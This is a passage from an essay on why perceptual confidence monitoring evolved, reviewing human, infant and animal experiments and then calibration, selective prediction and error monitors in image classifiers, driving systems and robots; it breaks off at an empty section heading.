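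These studies show that learning can improve monitoring, but not that learning created it. Training also improves running, which people evolved to do. Learning from an experimenter's feedback also differs from inheriting a method that earlier generations refined. Heyes and colleagues acknowledge that there is less evidence for cultural selection than for cultural learning. They propose testing whether people with greater metacognitive sensitivity are better at passing the skill on.

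Comparisons between cultures are of limited use here. Students in the United States, Australia and New Zealand express more confidence in their decisions than students in Japan, Hong Kong and Taiwan, but this could be because they feel equally sure and have different customs for expressing it. Heyes and colleagues think that brain scans count against this explanation, because the medial prefrontal cortex is more active in Westerners when they assess themselves. However, assessing oneself in general is different from judging how well one saw something briefly. As of 2020, they knew of no study that had compared metacognitive sensitivity across cultures.

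### Reading other minds first

Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people know their own attitudes, such as beliefs and intentions, by applying to themselves a capacity for reading other minds. If I see you hesitate at a door, I may infer that you doubt it is the right one. On his view, I learn about my own doubts in a similar way, by interpreting what I do, feel and imagine.

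Shea and colleagues propose that explicit metacognition is useful because it lets one person tell another how good a look they got. Carruthers instead holds that self-knowledge followed from the ability to understand other people, whether or not anyone shares that knowledge.

Fleming and Daw's second-order model fits Carruthers's view quite well, since it treats one's own action as evidence, just as a colleague's answer would be. But the same calculation could have evolved first for monitoring oneself and later helped people understand others. If Carruthers is right, people who are poor at reading others should also be poor at judging their own decisions, though a correlation alone would not show which ability came first.

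Carruthers's argument also has limited bearing on perception. *How we know our own minds* proposes that people can introspect perceptual events and mental images directly, and need to interpret themselves only to know their attitudes. Someone could therefore notice directly that a dog looks blurred, but would have to interpret themselves to know that they *believe* it is a dog. Confidence that a decision was right is closer to a belief than to a blurred appearance, so his argument may explain some confidence judgements without explaining how people monitor the quality of what they see.

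### Infants who ask for help

Researchers can test these ideas in infants, who have had little language or schooling. In *Infants ask for help when they know they don't know*, Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) hid a toy under one of two boxes while 80 infants aged 20 months watched. On some trials a curtain hid the toy's placement, so the infants could only guess. After 3 to 12 seconds, they pointed to the box they wanted. The researchers taught half the infants that they could ask a parent for help instead of pointing.

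Infants who had learned to ask for help pointed to the correct box 66% of the time, against 56% for infants who had not. They gave about as many correct answers as the others but fewer wrong ones, as we would expect if they asked mainly when they were about to make a mistake. They asked more often after longer delays and when they had not seen the toy hidden. There were at most two trials at each level of difficulty, so they had little chance to learn by trial and error which trials to avoid.

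This is good evidence that infants can use their uncertainty to guide communication well before they can describe it, since children under four often fail to judge their own knowledge in words. But the task tested memory, not perception. Heyes and colleagues cite more direct evidence about perception from three-year-olds, who showed some metacognitive sensitivity when they could point to pictures to show how sure they were.

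There is some support for both the cultural and the genetic accounts. Infants in the control group sometimes turned to their parents without training, but no more often on hard trials than on easy ones, and 14 of the 40 trained infants never asked for help. Infants may therefore have to learn that asking works. But a brief lesson is very unlikely to have created the uncertainty they used to decide when to ask. Shea and colleagues expect competence to emerge early and without instruction if genes shaped explicit metacognition. Here, monitoring seems to have emerged early, but infants seem to have needed instruction to use it in communication.

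Other studies suggest that infants ask for information even earlier. In *I don't know but I know who to ask*, Bazhydai, Westermann and Parise found that 12-month-olds turned selectively to the best-informed adult, and only when they needed information. *Growing Communicators* (2026) reports that toddlers sought information or help about five times an hour, in just over 8% of the interactions observed. Neither finding shows that the children represented their own uncertainty, since a child could learn to look at an adult whenever an object is unfamiliar. The findings also do little to test Carruthers's view, because researchers disagree about how much infants understand about other minds.

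### Why monitoring began and why people can report it

The social accounts are better at explaining why people can report their confidence than why monitoring began. A report of uncertainty is useful only if it depends on a signal that varies with the speaker's accuracy. Shea and colleagues, like Heyes and colleagues, assume that implicit monitoring already supplies this signal. Some experiments suggest that other species also monitor their perception without telling each other about it. If so, the whole ability is unlikely to have originated in communication.

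People could have shared their confidence before anyone could describe their own reliability. People who are unsure tend to respond more slowly, and others can see them hesitate. *Knowing Ourselves Together* describes how posture, movement and tone of voice convey confidence automatically. *Action-based confidence sharing and collective decision making* reports that two people moving something together can use touch to agree on what they perceive, and that this is faster than talking and no less accurate. An early listener could therefore have benefited from a companion's hesitation even if the companion didn't monitor their own perception. Selection or culture could later have favoured more deliberate signals.

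People's confidence keeps developing after they choose, which fits its later use in communication. But late confidence also helps a person correct a mistake or learn from it, so it is not specific to communication. A feature of monitoring that helps listeners but not an individual acting alone would be stronger evidence. The obvious candidate is a scale of confidence shared across people, but the matching experiments suggest that partners have to work one out between themselves.

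## Which animals monitor their perception?

Other species cannot describe their confidence, but researchers can let them decline a difficult test, usually for a small guaranteed reward, and see when they do. This choice is called an opt-out response. Researchers can also let animals bet on their answers, or measure how long they will wait for a reward that comes only if they were right.

The four accounts predict monitoring in different animals. If monitoring evolved to tell perception from imagination, it should occur in animals that simulate events that are not happening. If it evolved for planning over long distances, it should be common in animals that see far and rare in small fish. If it evolved to control when to look again or act, it should occur in any animal for which looking again has drawbacks and mistakes do harm, and this could include insects. If it evolved for telling others,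 it should be strongest in humans and perhaps absent in other animals.

These predictions overlap a good deal. A monkey lives on land, sees far, probably imagines things and has to decide when to look again, so evidence of monitoring in monkeys counts against only the social account. Animals that fit only one account are more useful for deciding between the accounts.

### Declining a difficult test

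The first test of this kind, published in 1995, used a bottlenose dolphin called Natua. Smith, Jackson and Church (2019) describe it in *The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty*. Natua made one response ("high") to a tone of exactly 2,100 Hz and another ("low") to any lower tone, down to 1,200 Hz. A third response let him skip the trial and move to an easy one. He responded "high" and "low" equally often to tones of about 2,080 Hz, and he skipped most often at around 2,085 Hz, roughly an eighth of a semitone below the high tone. People who did the same task behaved almost identically.

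On some trials Natua also swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who did not know the pitch rated how hesitant this behaviour looked, and their ratings varied with pitch much as his skipping did.

In 2007, Foote and Crystal tested rats that had learned to classify noises of 2 to 3.6 seconds as short and noises of 4.4 to 8 seconds as long, according to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*. After each noise, a rat could usually take the test or decline it. Pressing the correct lever earned 6 pellets, pressing the wrong one earned none and declining earned 3 (Crystal, 2019). The rats declined more often when the noise was harder to classify. When they had to take the test, their accuracy fell further on hard noises than when they had chosen to take it.

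The rats had little reason to decline under these payoffs. A rat that guesses between two levers is right half the time and earns 3 pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining. Declining could spare it a gamble, and perhaps some time, but not earn it more food. The result suggests that rats respond to uncertainty even when they gain almost nothing by doing so.

Honey bees show a similar pattern. In *Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices*, Perry and Barron (2013) gave bees a visual choice in which the right answer earned sugar solution and the wrong one a bitter liquid, and let them leave without choosing. The bees left more often when the choice was difficult, and this improved their success rate. An earlier conference abstract, *Honey bees avoiding decisions* (Perry and Barron, 2012), reported that only some bees did this. Those bees also opted out appropriately in a newly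 learned task, and took longer to opt out on harder trials.

### Bets and waiting times

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, let monkeys decline to answer only after they had seen the stimulus. Two rhesus monkeys watched a cloud of moving dots for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds and judged its overall direction. On half the trials, at least half a second after the dots disappeared, a third target appeared, which they could choose for a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the reward for a correct answer. The monkeys did not know in advance whether this target would appear, so they had to judge the direction every time.

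The monkeys chose the sure reward more often when the motion of the dots was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they judged the motion correctly more often than on trials without the offer, at almost every level of difficulty. This was still true when the researchers replayed identical patterns of dots. The monkeys must therefore have used something that varied inside their brains, as well as the difficulty of the display.

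The researchers also recorded from 70 neurons in the parietal cortex whose activity builds up as a monkey decides. Activity was high before the monkey chose the direction a neuron favoured, low before it chose the opposite direction, and intermediate before it took the sure reward. The activity varied too little from trial to trial for the intermediate average to be a mixture of high and low trials. Random fluctuations in a single neuron's activity helped to predict whether the monkey would take the sure reward.

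Later work strengthens the link between these decision signals and confidence. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found that neurons in the same area carry information about whether a choice is right shortly before the monkey reports it. *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* reports that silencing part of a motion-sensitive visual area temporarily shifted both the monkeys' choices and their bets. These findings are good evidence that monkeys act on a signal of confidence, but weaker evidence for a separate monitor, since one signal seems to supply much of the information for both the decision and the bet.

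In 2008, Kepecs and colleagues looked for a confidence signal in rats. The rats smelled a mixture of two odours, went left or right depending on which was stronger, and waited for water. The researchers recorded activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to evaluate outcomes. *Metacognition in human decision-making* cites a rat study and Kiani and Shadlen's work as claims to have found neurons that encode confidence.

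The rat study tested the prediction that, if confidence reflects a sample's distance from the boundary between the answers, it should rise with the clarity of the mixture after right choices and fall with it after wrong ones. Suppose σ is 1 and samples average 2 from the boundary for clear mixtures and 0.5 for hard ones. After right choices, the average distance is 2.1 for clear mixtures and 1.0 for hard ones. After wrong choices, it is 0.4 for clear mixtures and 0.6 for hard ones, because a clear mixture leads to an error only when the sample is unusually misleading. Many of the neurons followed the predicted pattern, and so did the rats' willingness to keep waiting.

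Waiting times can reflect a learned expectation about an option rather than perceptual doubt. In *Temporal dynamics of choice behavior in rats and humans*, both species spent longer responding for a reward after choosing the option that had been rewarded more often. But such an expectation would be the same for clear and hard mixtures, so it cannot explain the results with odours. *Contributions of anterior cingulate cortex and basolateral amygdala to decision confidence* also found that rats' waiting times reflected confidence in a perceptual judgement much more closely than their reaction times did.

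### Looking again

Researchers have also tested whether animals look again when they need to. In a common version, an experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and the animal can bend down to look inside before choosing. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report that all the great apes look more often when they have not seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, the apes cut back on unnecessary looks but still look when they need to.

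*What You See Is What You Get?* found that ravens and large-brained parrots called keas also inspect the tubes mainly when they don't know where the food is. But a bird could do this by searching whenever it has no location to go to, without representing its own ignorance. These tests also compare seeing the food with not seeing it, whereas perceptual monitoring is mostly about how good a view was.

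In an experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, which Subias and colleagues describe, chimpanzees chose between two boxes holding rewards of different sizes. The boxes then turned to show another window, where a lens could make the larger reward look smaller. When the new view conflicted with their first choice, the chimpanzees looked into the boxes from above before choosing again. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds did not. The chimpanzees may have looked again because they doubted what they had seen, or simply because they had two incompatible estimates of which reward was larger.

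### Failures and mixed results

Pigeons have often failed such tests, or passed them in ways that have simpler explanations. The early studies used only three birds each, according to *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, and later ones with different tasks had more success. In one, some pigeons and bantams (small chickens) expressed confidence appropriately after a perceptual choice. Large-billed crows could judge their memory after a test but not before it.

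Loconsole, Schnell and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty monitoring in Eurasian jays (Garrulus glandarius)*, tested seven jays. An experimenter hid a favourite food under one of two red cups and moved the cups either once (easy trials) or three to four times (difficult trials). The bird could then lift a red cup or take its second-favourite food from under a blue one. Three jays chose the blue cup on 71–75% of the difficult trials, against 7–38% of the easy ones. When they did choose a red cup on difficult trials, they were right at least 80% of the time. The other four chose the blue cup on 14–43% of the difficult trials and did no better than chance on the rest.

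Loconsole and colleagues argue that a bird that had only learned to avoid long shuffles would have performed at chance when it did choose a red cup. But each bird had only 44 difficult trials, and the jay that opted out most reliably tried a red cup on about 12 of them and got about 10 right. Because the blue cup was always available, we also can't tell whether opting out improved these birds' accuracy or whether they were better at following the cups to begin with. The task also requires keeping track of a hidden object, so it tests memory and attention at least as much as perception.

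Results also conflict within mammals. Four rats in the 2023 study that mentions the pigeons did not seek information in advance when they needed it. In another 2023 study, *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often in a task that required it than in one that did not. Subias and colleagues conclude that apes and some macaques can monitor their own cognition, but consider the evidence on capuchin monkeys unclear.

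A species that passes one test probably has some of the relevant ability, even if it fails another. It is risky to conclude from a failure that a species lacks the ability, because an animal can also fail when the task doesn't suit it, when it dislikes waiting or when it likes to gamble. Researchers may also be more likely to keep looking for an ability in animals they already consider clever.

### Simpler explanations

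An animal can opt out of a test sensibly without monitoring its own perception. The simplest possibility is that it treats difficult stimuli as a third category. A rat might learn to press one lever for short noises, press another for long ones and decline the test after intermediate ones, because pressing a lever after those has rarely earned it much reward.

Smith and colleagues, who include the leader of the dolphin study, think this cannot explain what Natua did. They argue that no known auditory system could pick out a separate category of tones so close to the high one. At the threshold, an animal cannot tell which of two kinds of stimulus it has heard, rather than hearing a third kind.

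This argument rules out a category of tones but not a category of internal signals. Suppose the monkeys in the dot experiment received signals averaging 1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, with a standard deviation of 1. When a signal was within about 0.7 of zero, their chance of being right was below 80%, so the sure reward was worth more. A monkey that had learned this from past rewards would opt out on a third of trials and be right on 93% of the rest, instead of 84% without opting out. Its signal would vary even between viewings of identical displays, so the replayed dots do not rule out a learned habit of opting out when the signal is near zero.

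Smith and colleagues reply that associative models are too flexible to be informative, since they could also fit the choices of a person who was plainly aware of being unsure. This criticism is fair, but it also means that the pattern of opting out cannot show that an animal is aware of being unsure. Similarly, *A recurrent neural network framework for flexible and adaptive decision making* describes an artificial network that was trained on the monkeys' task and chose the sure target in much the same pattern as the monkeys did.

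Better evidence against learned habits comes from experiments that change the rewards or the task. In some, monkeys received the rewards and penalties for several trials together, so they could not easily connect an outcome with a particular stimulus. They still declined the hardest trials. In 2007, Kornell and colleagues trained monkeys to bet on their perceptual judgements and then gave them a memory task, where a habit tied to particular sights could not have helped them. The monkeys still bet more on their right answers than on their wrong ones.

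An animal may also opt out only because neither answer attracts it much. Researchers can prevent this by offering the opt-out before the test, when there is no answer for it to compete with yet, or by asking for a bet afterwards. Apes and macaques have passed both kinds of test. If the responses were only competing, a better reward should also make an animal answer at once instead of checking, but apes looked into the tubes more often when the reward was better.

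An animal might also use its own hesitation as a cue to whether it is right. This would be useful even to an insect, since *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* found that bees that made their first choice sooner were more accurate. Monkeys seem to use more than hesitation. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance*, four monkeys waited longer after judgements that were more likely to be right, in both perception and memory, and their reaction times did not explain the difference. An animal that relies on hesitation could still be using metacognition. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* points out that such behaviour contributes to people's reports of confidence.

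Carruthers accepts that animals are sometimes uncertain but denies that they need to represent their uncertainty. On his view, a monkey facing a hard choice may judge that answering is risky, or feel anxious, and take the safer option. The anxiety is about what might happen, and the monkey need not know that a poor view caused it. Subias and colleagues trace a similar distinction to Perner, who separates being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

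Two findings have been used to argue that monkeys monitor their own perception and memory. First, monkeys with an impaired dorsolateral prefrontal cortex can perceive or remember normally but judge their own performance badly, as can people with the same impairment. The judgement therefore depends on something besides the perception or memory. Second, monkeys are prone to illusions of confidence, in which an irrelevant feature of the test makes them overestimate or underestimate how well they have done. But both findings are also consistent with monkeys assessing only risk, since the prefrontal cortex could make that assessment and a misleading cue could distort it.

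| Simpler explanation | Useful control | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The animal avoids particular stimuli | A new task or new stimuli | It has a general habit of avoiding weak signals |
| Past rewards favour opting out | Rewards for several trials together, at the end | It brings habits from earlier training |
| Opting out wins by default | An opt-out before the test or a bet after it | A weak signal affects the bet directly |
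| The animal responds to its own hesitation | An opt-out before the test; checks on response speed | It uses some other bodily cue |
| The animal feels anxious about the outcome | Impairing judgement while sparing perception | The impaired system assesses only risk |

As experiments become better controlled, the remaining associative explanations begin to resemble monitoring. An animal with a habit of opting out whenever signals are weak, across several senses and tasks, would behave much like one that monitors its perception. The habit would count as implicit metacognition under the lenient definition that Shea and colleagues use. It is harder to establish whether the habit involves a higher-order representation, because a weak signal can affect behaviour even if the animal doesn't represent the signal as weak.

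An animal that monitored the noise in its vision would learn to trust strong signals less when the noise increased, whereas an animal relying on a fixed habit would keep trusting them. In Zylberberg and colleagues' experiment, neither monkeys nor people learned to trust them less, at least in the short term.

### How old is monitoring?

The evidence is strongest for macaques and apes, including humans. In both macaques and humans, confidence depends partly on similar areas of the prefrontal cortex, so they probably inherited at least part of the ability to monitor perception from their last common ancestor, which lived roughly 25 to 30 million years ago. If rats and dolphins use the same mechanism, it could be as old as the common ancestor of all these mammals, which lived about 90 million years ago or earlier. But nobody has shown that they do, and rats may use a simpler one.

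Birds and mammals last shared an ancestor over 300 million years ago. If both inherited monitoring from it, pigeons should have the ability too, unless their lineage lost it, and later positive results suggest that some pigeons may. If monitoring instead evolved separately in mammals and some birds, that would tell us more about its function, but the bird results are still too mixed to show which happened. Some of the most likely species may also monitor their memory for a different reason, which is that they need to find food they have hidden. Jays do this, and *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* proposes arctic foxes as good candidates for the same reason.

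Bees and monkeys last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago, when animals had much simpler eyes and brains, so they very probably did not inherit a monitor of detailed vision from that ancestor. Their similar behaviour may instead be due to convergence, in which separate lineages evolve similar solutions to the same problem. A bee loses time when it hovers to inspect a flower, but it loses more by landing on the wrong one. If bees and monkeys evolved monitoring separately, that would therefore support the control account.

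Bees may opt out of hard trials by a simpler mechanism than monitoring their uncertainty. In many nervous systems, possible actions compete, so a bee can leave because neither of two landings attracts it strongly. Perry and Barron leave open whether the bees assess their uncertainty or rely on association. In *What bees don't know can help them*, published in The Conversation, Perry adds that we don't know which is simpler for a bee's brain, since even an associative explanation requires the bee to tell easy trials from hard ones. Researchers have not tested bees with the full range of controls they have used with monkeys, so bees are only a possible case of monitoring that evolved independently.

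The species evidence gives little support to the sensory-horizons argument. Natua and the rats judged sounds or smells, and bees see fine detail only at close range. Dolphins and rats descend from animals that lived on land, so proponents can say that their monitoring began with long sight. Pigeons are harder for them to explain, since they see far but have often failed tests of monitoring. Fish would be a better test. If fish that see only a body length or two passed well-controlled tests, long sight could not be necessary for monitoring.

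The strong version of the social account has the least support, because monkeys and rats seem to use confidence signals for their own benefit in tasks where they have no one to communicate them to.

### Why confidence tests do not test reality monitoring

None of these experiments tests whether an animal can tell that a signal came from outside. They vary how clear a stimulus is, how long it lasts or how closely it resembles another, and an animal can respond to these differences without distinguishing perception from imagination. If an animal based its confidence on how far a signal was from the boundary between two answers, it would bet with high confidence on a vivid imagined signal, which could be as far from that boundary as a real one. People's confidence ratings did not separate imagination from perception in the experiment by Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming.

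A direct test would have to make an animal generate its own signal. Researchers could teach a rat that a faint light always follows a certain tone, then sometimes play the tone alone and reward the rat for reporting correctly whether the light appeared. If the tone made the rat report lights that were not there and wait confidently for its reward, its confidence would not depend on where the signal came from. If it reported few such lights, it might be discounting what it expected to see, but the tone might also have produced no imagery. The researchers would therefore need to record from the rat's visual cortex to check that the tone alone had produced a signal like the one a real light produces.

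## Would an artificial perceiver need to monitor itself?

Each account of why monitoring evolved describes a problem that a perceiving machine could face too. A robot might confuse its simulations with its camera images, stop looking too soon, or fail to warn the person working beside it. But a designer can use solutions that evolution could not, and most artificial classifiers already attach a probability to each answer. "An 80% chance of a pedestrian" is a first-order representation, but it can also serve as the machine's confidence. A separate monitor is worth building only if it works better than using that probability.

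### Confidence on unfamiliar images

An image classifier first computes a raw score for each category it knows, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 100%. With two categories, the conversion is

P(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(cat score − dog score)))

A classifier trained on cats and dogs might give a clear photograph of a cat a score of 5 for cat and 1 for dog, which translates to a 98% probability of cat. It might give a photograph of an aeroplane 1 for cat and −3 for dog. Both scores are lower because the aeroplane looks much less like either animal, but the difference between them is still 4, so the probability of cat is again 98%. The classifier cannot answer "neither", and its training did not require it to learn what distinguishes cats and dogs from aeroplanes.

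Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem has no simple fix. They tested 14 image classifiers with several measures of uncertainty, including the highest raw score. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones. Checking for unusual activity inside the network can also fail. In a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, dogs produced much the same activity as cats, and the check detected the dogs barely better than chance.

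Adding a category for "anything else" helped only when the unfamiliar images resembled the training examples. Training a network to report low confidence on a wide range of odd images made it better at detecting most unfamiliar categories, but lowered its accuracy on altered images of familiar things by over ten points. This matters because unfamiliar images don't always mislead a classifier. A hospital that buys a new scanner wants its classifier to read the new images correctly, and would gain little from a monitor that flagged all of them.

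### Calibration since 2017

In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tended to be overconfident even on familiar kinds of images. A common remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a constant chosen using a separate set of labelled images. Dividing by 2 would lower the cat's 98% to 88%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts a 2019 finding by Ovadia and colleagues that calibration gets worse when conditions change, even if accuracy partly holds up.

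Calibration under changed conditions had improved by 2025. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, such as reading chest X-rays and identifying wild animals, and tested them on images from other scanners, places or populations. Classifiers that started from large pretrained networks were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and a further test indicated that this was because of the pretraining, not the networks' size. Averaging the outputs of several networks also helped, as did including a few unrelated pictures of textures when adjusting a single network's probabilities. But methods that improved calibration under changed conditions often made it worse on familiar images.

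These results are compatible with the pessimism of Li and colleagues, because the two groups studied different kinds of change. An X-ray from a new scanner still shows either a healthy or a diseased chest, so a classifier can label it correctly and can learn how often its labels are right. But a classifier that must divide all its probability between "cat" and "dog" will be wrong about an aeroplane, whatever the split.

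### Choosing which images to leave to someone else

A machine can use its confidence to decline some cases, which engineers call selective prediction. Suppose a detector gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong, and a monitor flags 150 images for a person to check. The table compares three ways of choosing those 150.

| How the monitor chooses 150 images | Errors it flags | Errors among the other 850 | Error rate on the other 850 |
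|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 | 85 | 10% |
| By a fairly good estimate of reliability | 60 | 40 | 4.7% |
| By a perfect ordering, errors first | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The fairly good monitor also flags 90 images that the detector got right. If the machine skipped every flagged image, it would avoid 60 errors but lose 90 correct answers. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than one and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good. If a person checks the flagged images and gets them all right, 40 errors remain in the whole set. If the person gets a tenth of them wrong, 55 remain.

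Better calibration alone would leave this table almost unchanged. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, point out that a correction that lowers every confidence value without changing their order flags the same 150 images. In their experiments, temperature scaling made confidence values more accurate but barely narrowed the gap between the classifier and a perfect ordering. Combining five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because their combined output ranked the images better. A machine therefore needs good metacognitive sensitivity as well as calibration, just as observer A did.

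### When a separate estimate helps

Whether a separate monitor can provide a better ordering depends on what information it has. Suppose a classifier assigns an 80% chance of a pedestrian to each image in a large set, half taken by day and half at night. Pedestrians appear in 95% of the daytime images and 65% of the nighttime ones. The classifier is calibrated on average but underconfident by day and overconfident at night.

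Suppose a monitor has to predict the classifier's squared error, which is the square of the difference between the probability and the truth (1 if a pedestrian is there, 0 if not). A monitor that used only the 80% would predict an average of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The true averages are 0.07 by day and 0.25 at night, so a monitor that also took darkness into account would predict the error better. But the designer could use the same information to correct the classifier, so that it gave 95% by day and 65% at night, and the monitor would then add nothing.

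Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, prove a general version of this for yes-or-no classification. If a separate monitor predicts the errors better than the classifier's own probabilities do, then those probabilities are miscalibrated on some identifiable group of inputs. The reverse also holds, except for probabilities near 50% when the error is squared, because the error is then about the same whichever answer is correct. In their experiments, separate monitors had a larger advantage when the classifier was worse calibrated within groups.

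Monitors can still be useful despite the theorem. If a company buys a classifier that it cannot retrain, a monitor is the only way to use what the company learns about the classifier's weaknesses. The monitor may also have information that the classifier lacks. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that buys an X-ray classifier but also has its doctors' observations and the patient's history. Similarly, in Fleming and Daw's model of human confidence, the monitor can detect errors only if its sample differs from the one used to make the decision.

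A small test on familiar images fits this analysis. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network that misclassified 7.1% of its test images, then set thresholds designed to keep errors below 5% among accepted images. A threshold based only on the spread of the network's probabilities accepted 84.8% of the images, with an error rate of 2.05%. Adding a measure of how unusual the network's internal response to each image was reduced the share accepted to 80.6%, and the error rate rose slightly to 2.21%. The test used only one network and one dataset, and it included no images from changed conditions, where the extra measure would be most likely to help.

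### MetaCOG

A monitor usually needs examples of past mistakes to learn from, and a deployed machine may have nobody to point them out. *MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) presents a monitor that works without such feedback. It takes the output of an existing object detector, without access to the detector's internal workings. For each category of object, it estimates how often the detector misses an object that is in view and how many objects it falsely detects per image.

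MetaCOG can do this because it assumes that each object has a position in three-dimensional space, that two objects cannot occupy the same place, and that the objects in a room stay the same while a camera moves around it. It also receives the camera's position for every image. If the detector finds a chair in one image but not in the next, and the same spot is still in view, at least one of the results must be wrong.

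An earlier, simpler version, which Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020) presented in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*, shows how errors can be identified. Suppose a detector finds a cone and a cylinder in one view of a scene, a cone, a cylinder and a sphere in a second view, and only a cone in a third. The best explanation is probably that the scene contains a cone and a cylinder, and that the detector missed the cylinder once and falsely detected the sphere once. The model then adjusts its estimates of how often the detector misses cylinders and falsely detects spheres.

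MetaCOG repeats this process over many scenes:

1. It considers many possible combinations of a room's contents and the detector's error rates.
2. It gives more weight to combinations that make the actual detections likely.
3. It projects the inferred objects back onto the images and matches them with the detections. An object without a detection counts as a miss, and a detection without an object counts as false.
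4. It updates the error rates and uses them as its starting point for the next room.

A detector's error rates can matter more than the number of detections. Suppose a detector finds a lamp in 4 of 10 images of a room, half of all rooms contain a lamp, and errors in different images are independent. If the detector misses lamps 60% of the time and falsely detects one in 5% of images, the chance that the room contains a lamp is over 99%. If it misses lamps only 10% of the time but falsely detects one in 30% of images, the chance is below 0.1%. A rule that accepted only objects detected in most of the images would reject the lamp in both cases.

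Berke and colleagues tested MetaCOG with three detectors on computer-generated rooms. MetaCOG learned from 50 videos of 20 images each, and they measured its accuracy on 50 more. For comparison, they ran a version with the same assumptions about objects but fixed error rates.

| Detector | Accuracy alone | With fixed error rates | With learned error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 54% | 56% | 72% |
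| Faster R-CNN | 69% | 58% | 76% |
| DETR | 16% | 31% | 32% |

On average, MetaCOG was 13.9 percentage points more accurate than the detectors alone and 11.4 points more accurate than the version with fixed error rates. Its estimates of the detectors' error rates correlated well with the true rates (r = 0.88), and it did most of its learning in the first 20 videos. For DETR, however, learning the rates barely improved accuracy, perhaps because the fixed rates happened to suit that detector. In a separate simulation of 40,000 detectors, learning the rates helped only when at least 12% of the detections were wrong.

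MetaCOG is one of the clearest examples of a machine that benefits from a higher-order representation, since the rates it learns describe the detector and not the room. But it had favourable conditions, because nothing in the rooms moved, the camera's position was known exactly, and every object of a given category looked the same. If a cat walked out of the room halfway through a video, MetaCOG would have to treat some correct results as errors. It also cannot tell when a particular view is poor, because it learns how reliable the detector is for each category.

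The team then used MetaCOG's inferences as training labels for Faster R-CNN, and the detector improved. The first-order detector could therefore learn some of what the monitor had learned, as one would expect from the theorem about separate monitors.

### Vehicles and robots

Monitors for self-driving cars often read the activity inside a perception network, on the assumption that it contains signs of trouble missing from the final output. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested whether this access is necessary. They trained monitors to predict the failures of two driving systems and scored each monitor by the chance that it would rank a random failure as riskier than a random success, so guessing would score 0.5.

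| Driving system | Failure | Monitor that reads internal activity | Monitor that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet, which maps lanes from camera images | Lanes misplaced by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 |
| VAD, which plans the car's path | Path wrong by more than 2 m on average | 0.868 | 0.924 |

The better monitor for LaneSegNet received only the finished map, while the better one for VAD received the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path. Adding the system's internal activity did not clearly improve either monitor. The result for VAD could be partly circular, since the planned path helps to define the failure, but Advani and colleagues also found no clear improvement for other failures, such as touching the edge of the road.

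This is evidence against monitoring a network by looking inside it, but not against monitoring in general. The successful monitors were still separate programs trained on past failures, and the maps they flagged were worse than the others. The LaneSegNet monitor flagged a third of the images, and these had an average lane error of 0.65 m, compared with 0.43 m for the rest.

A warning is useful only if the car can act on it. The system in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) tries to correct perception while the car drives. In a simulator, a car with perfect perception completed all 54 test scenarios safely, but one with learned perception failed in 45. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and did no harm in the other nine scenarios. It uses a description, built from data, of the real situations that could produce each output of the perception system. In the 12 scenarios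 that remained unsafe, the true situation fell outside that description.

A robot can also monitor its progress instead of its vision. *RoboMonitor* (2026) describes a monitor that detected 15 of 18 failures while a real robot packed reels, and the robot recovered from 13 of them. Such a monitor can ignore visual errors that do no harm. But it may detect some harmful errors only after the robot has acted on them, which is too late if the robot has already dropped something fragile.

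### Labelling simulations

Some artificial agents plan with a learned world model, which predicts what they would observe after each possible action. Like an animal that imagines a predator, such an agent could mistake a prediction for an observation. The designer can usually prevent this by labeling each image at its source as coming from the camera or from the model. For a similar reason, the prey in Mugan and MacIver's chase needed no monitor. Even a machine that uses a single network both to perceive and to simulate can record which it is doing.

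Labelling a stream as observed or generated doesn't work when it contains both kinds of content. Suppose a robot predicts that a wall is 10 m away and its camera indicates 12 m, each with an error (σ) of 1 m. The best combined estimate is 11 m, with a σ of 0.71 m. If another part of the system then treats the 11 m as a new observation and combines it with the same prediction again, it will get 10.7 m, with a calculated σ of 0.58 m. The true σ is now 0.75 m, so the estimate is slightly worse than before but appears better. The same problem could arise if a system filled in the part of a scene hidden behind a truck and stored the result as an ordinary image.

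The simplest remedy is to keep predictions and observations separate for as long as possible, or to record how much each contributed. Once that record is lost, the machine would need something like Lau's discriminator to infer the source from the content, and a lifelike simulation would contain few clues to its source.

A correct label also does not guarantee that the content is true. If a camera is pointed at a poster of a pedestrian, the image is correctly labeled as coming from the camera, but a system that detects a real pedestrian in it is wrong. A label therefore cannot replace an estimate of reliability.

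### When to look again and what to tell people

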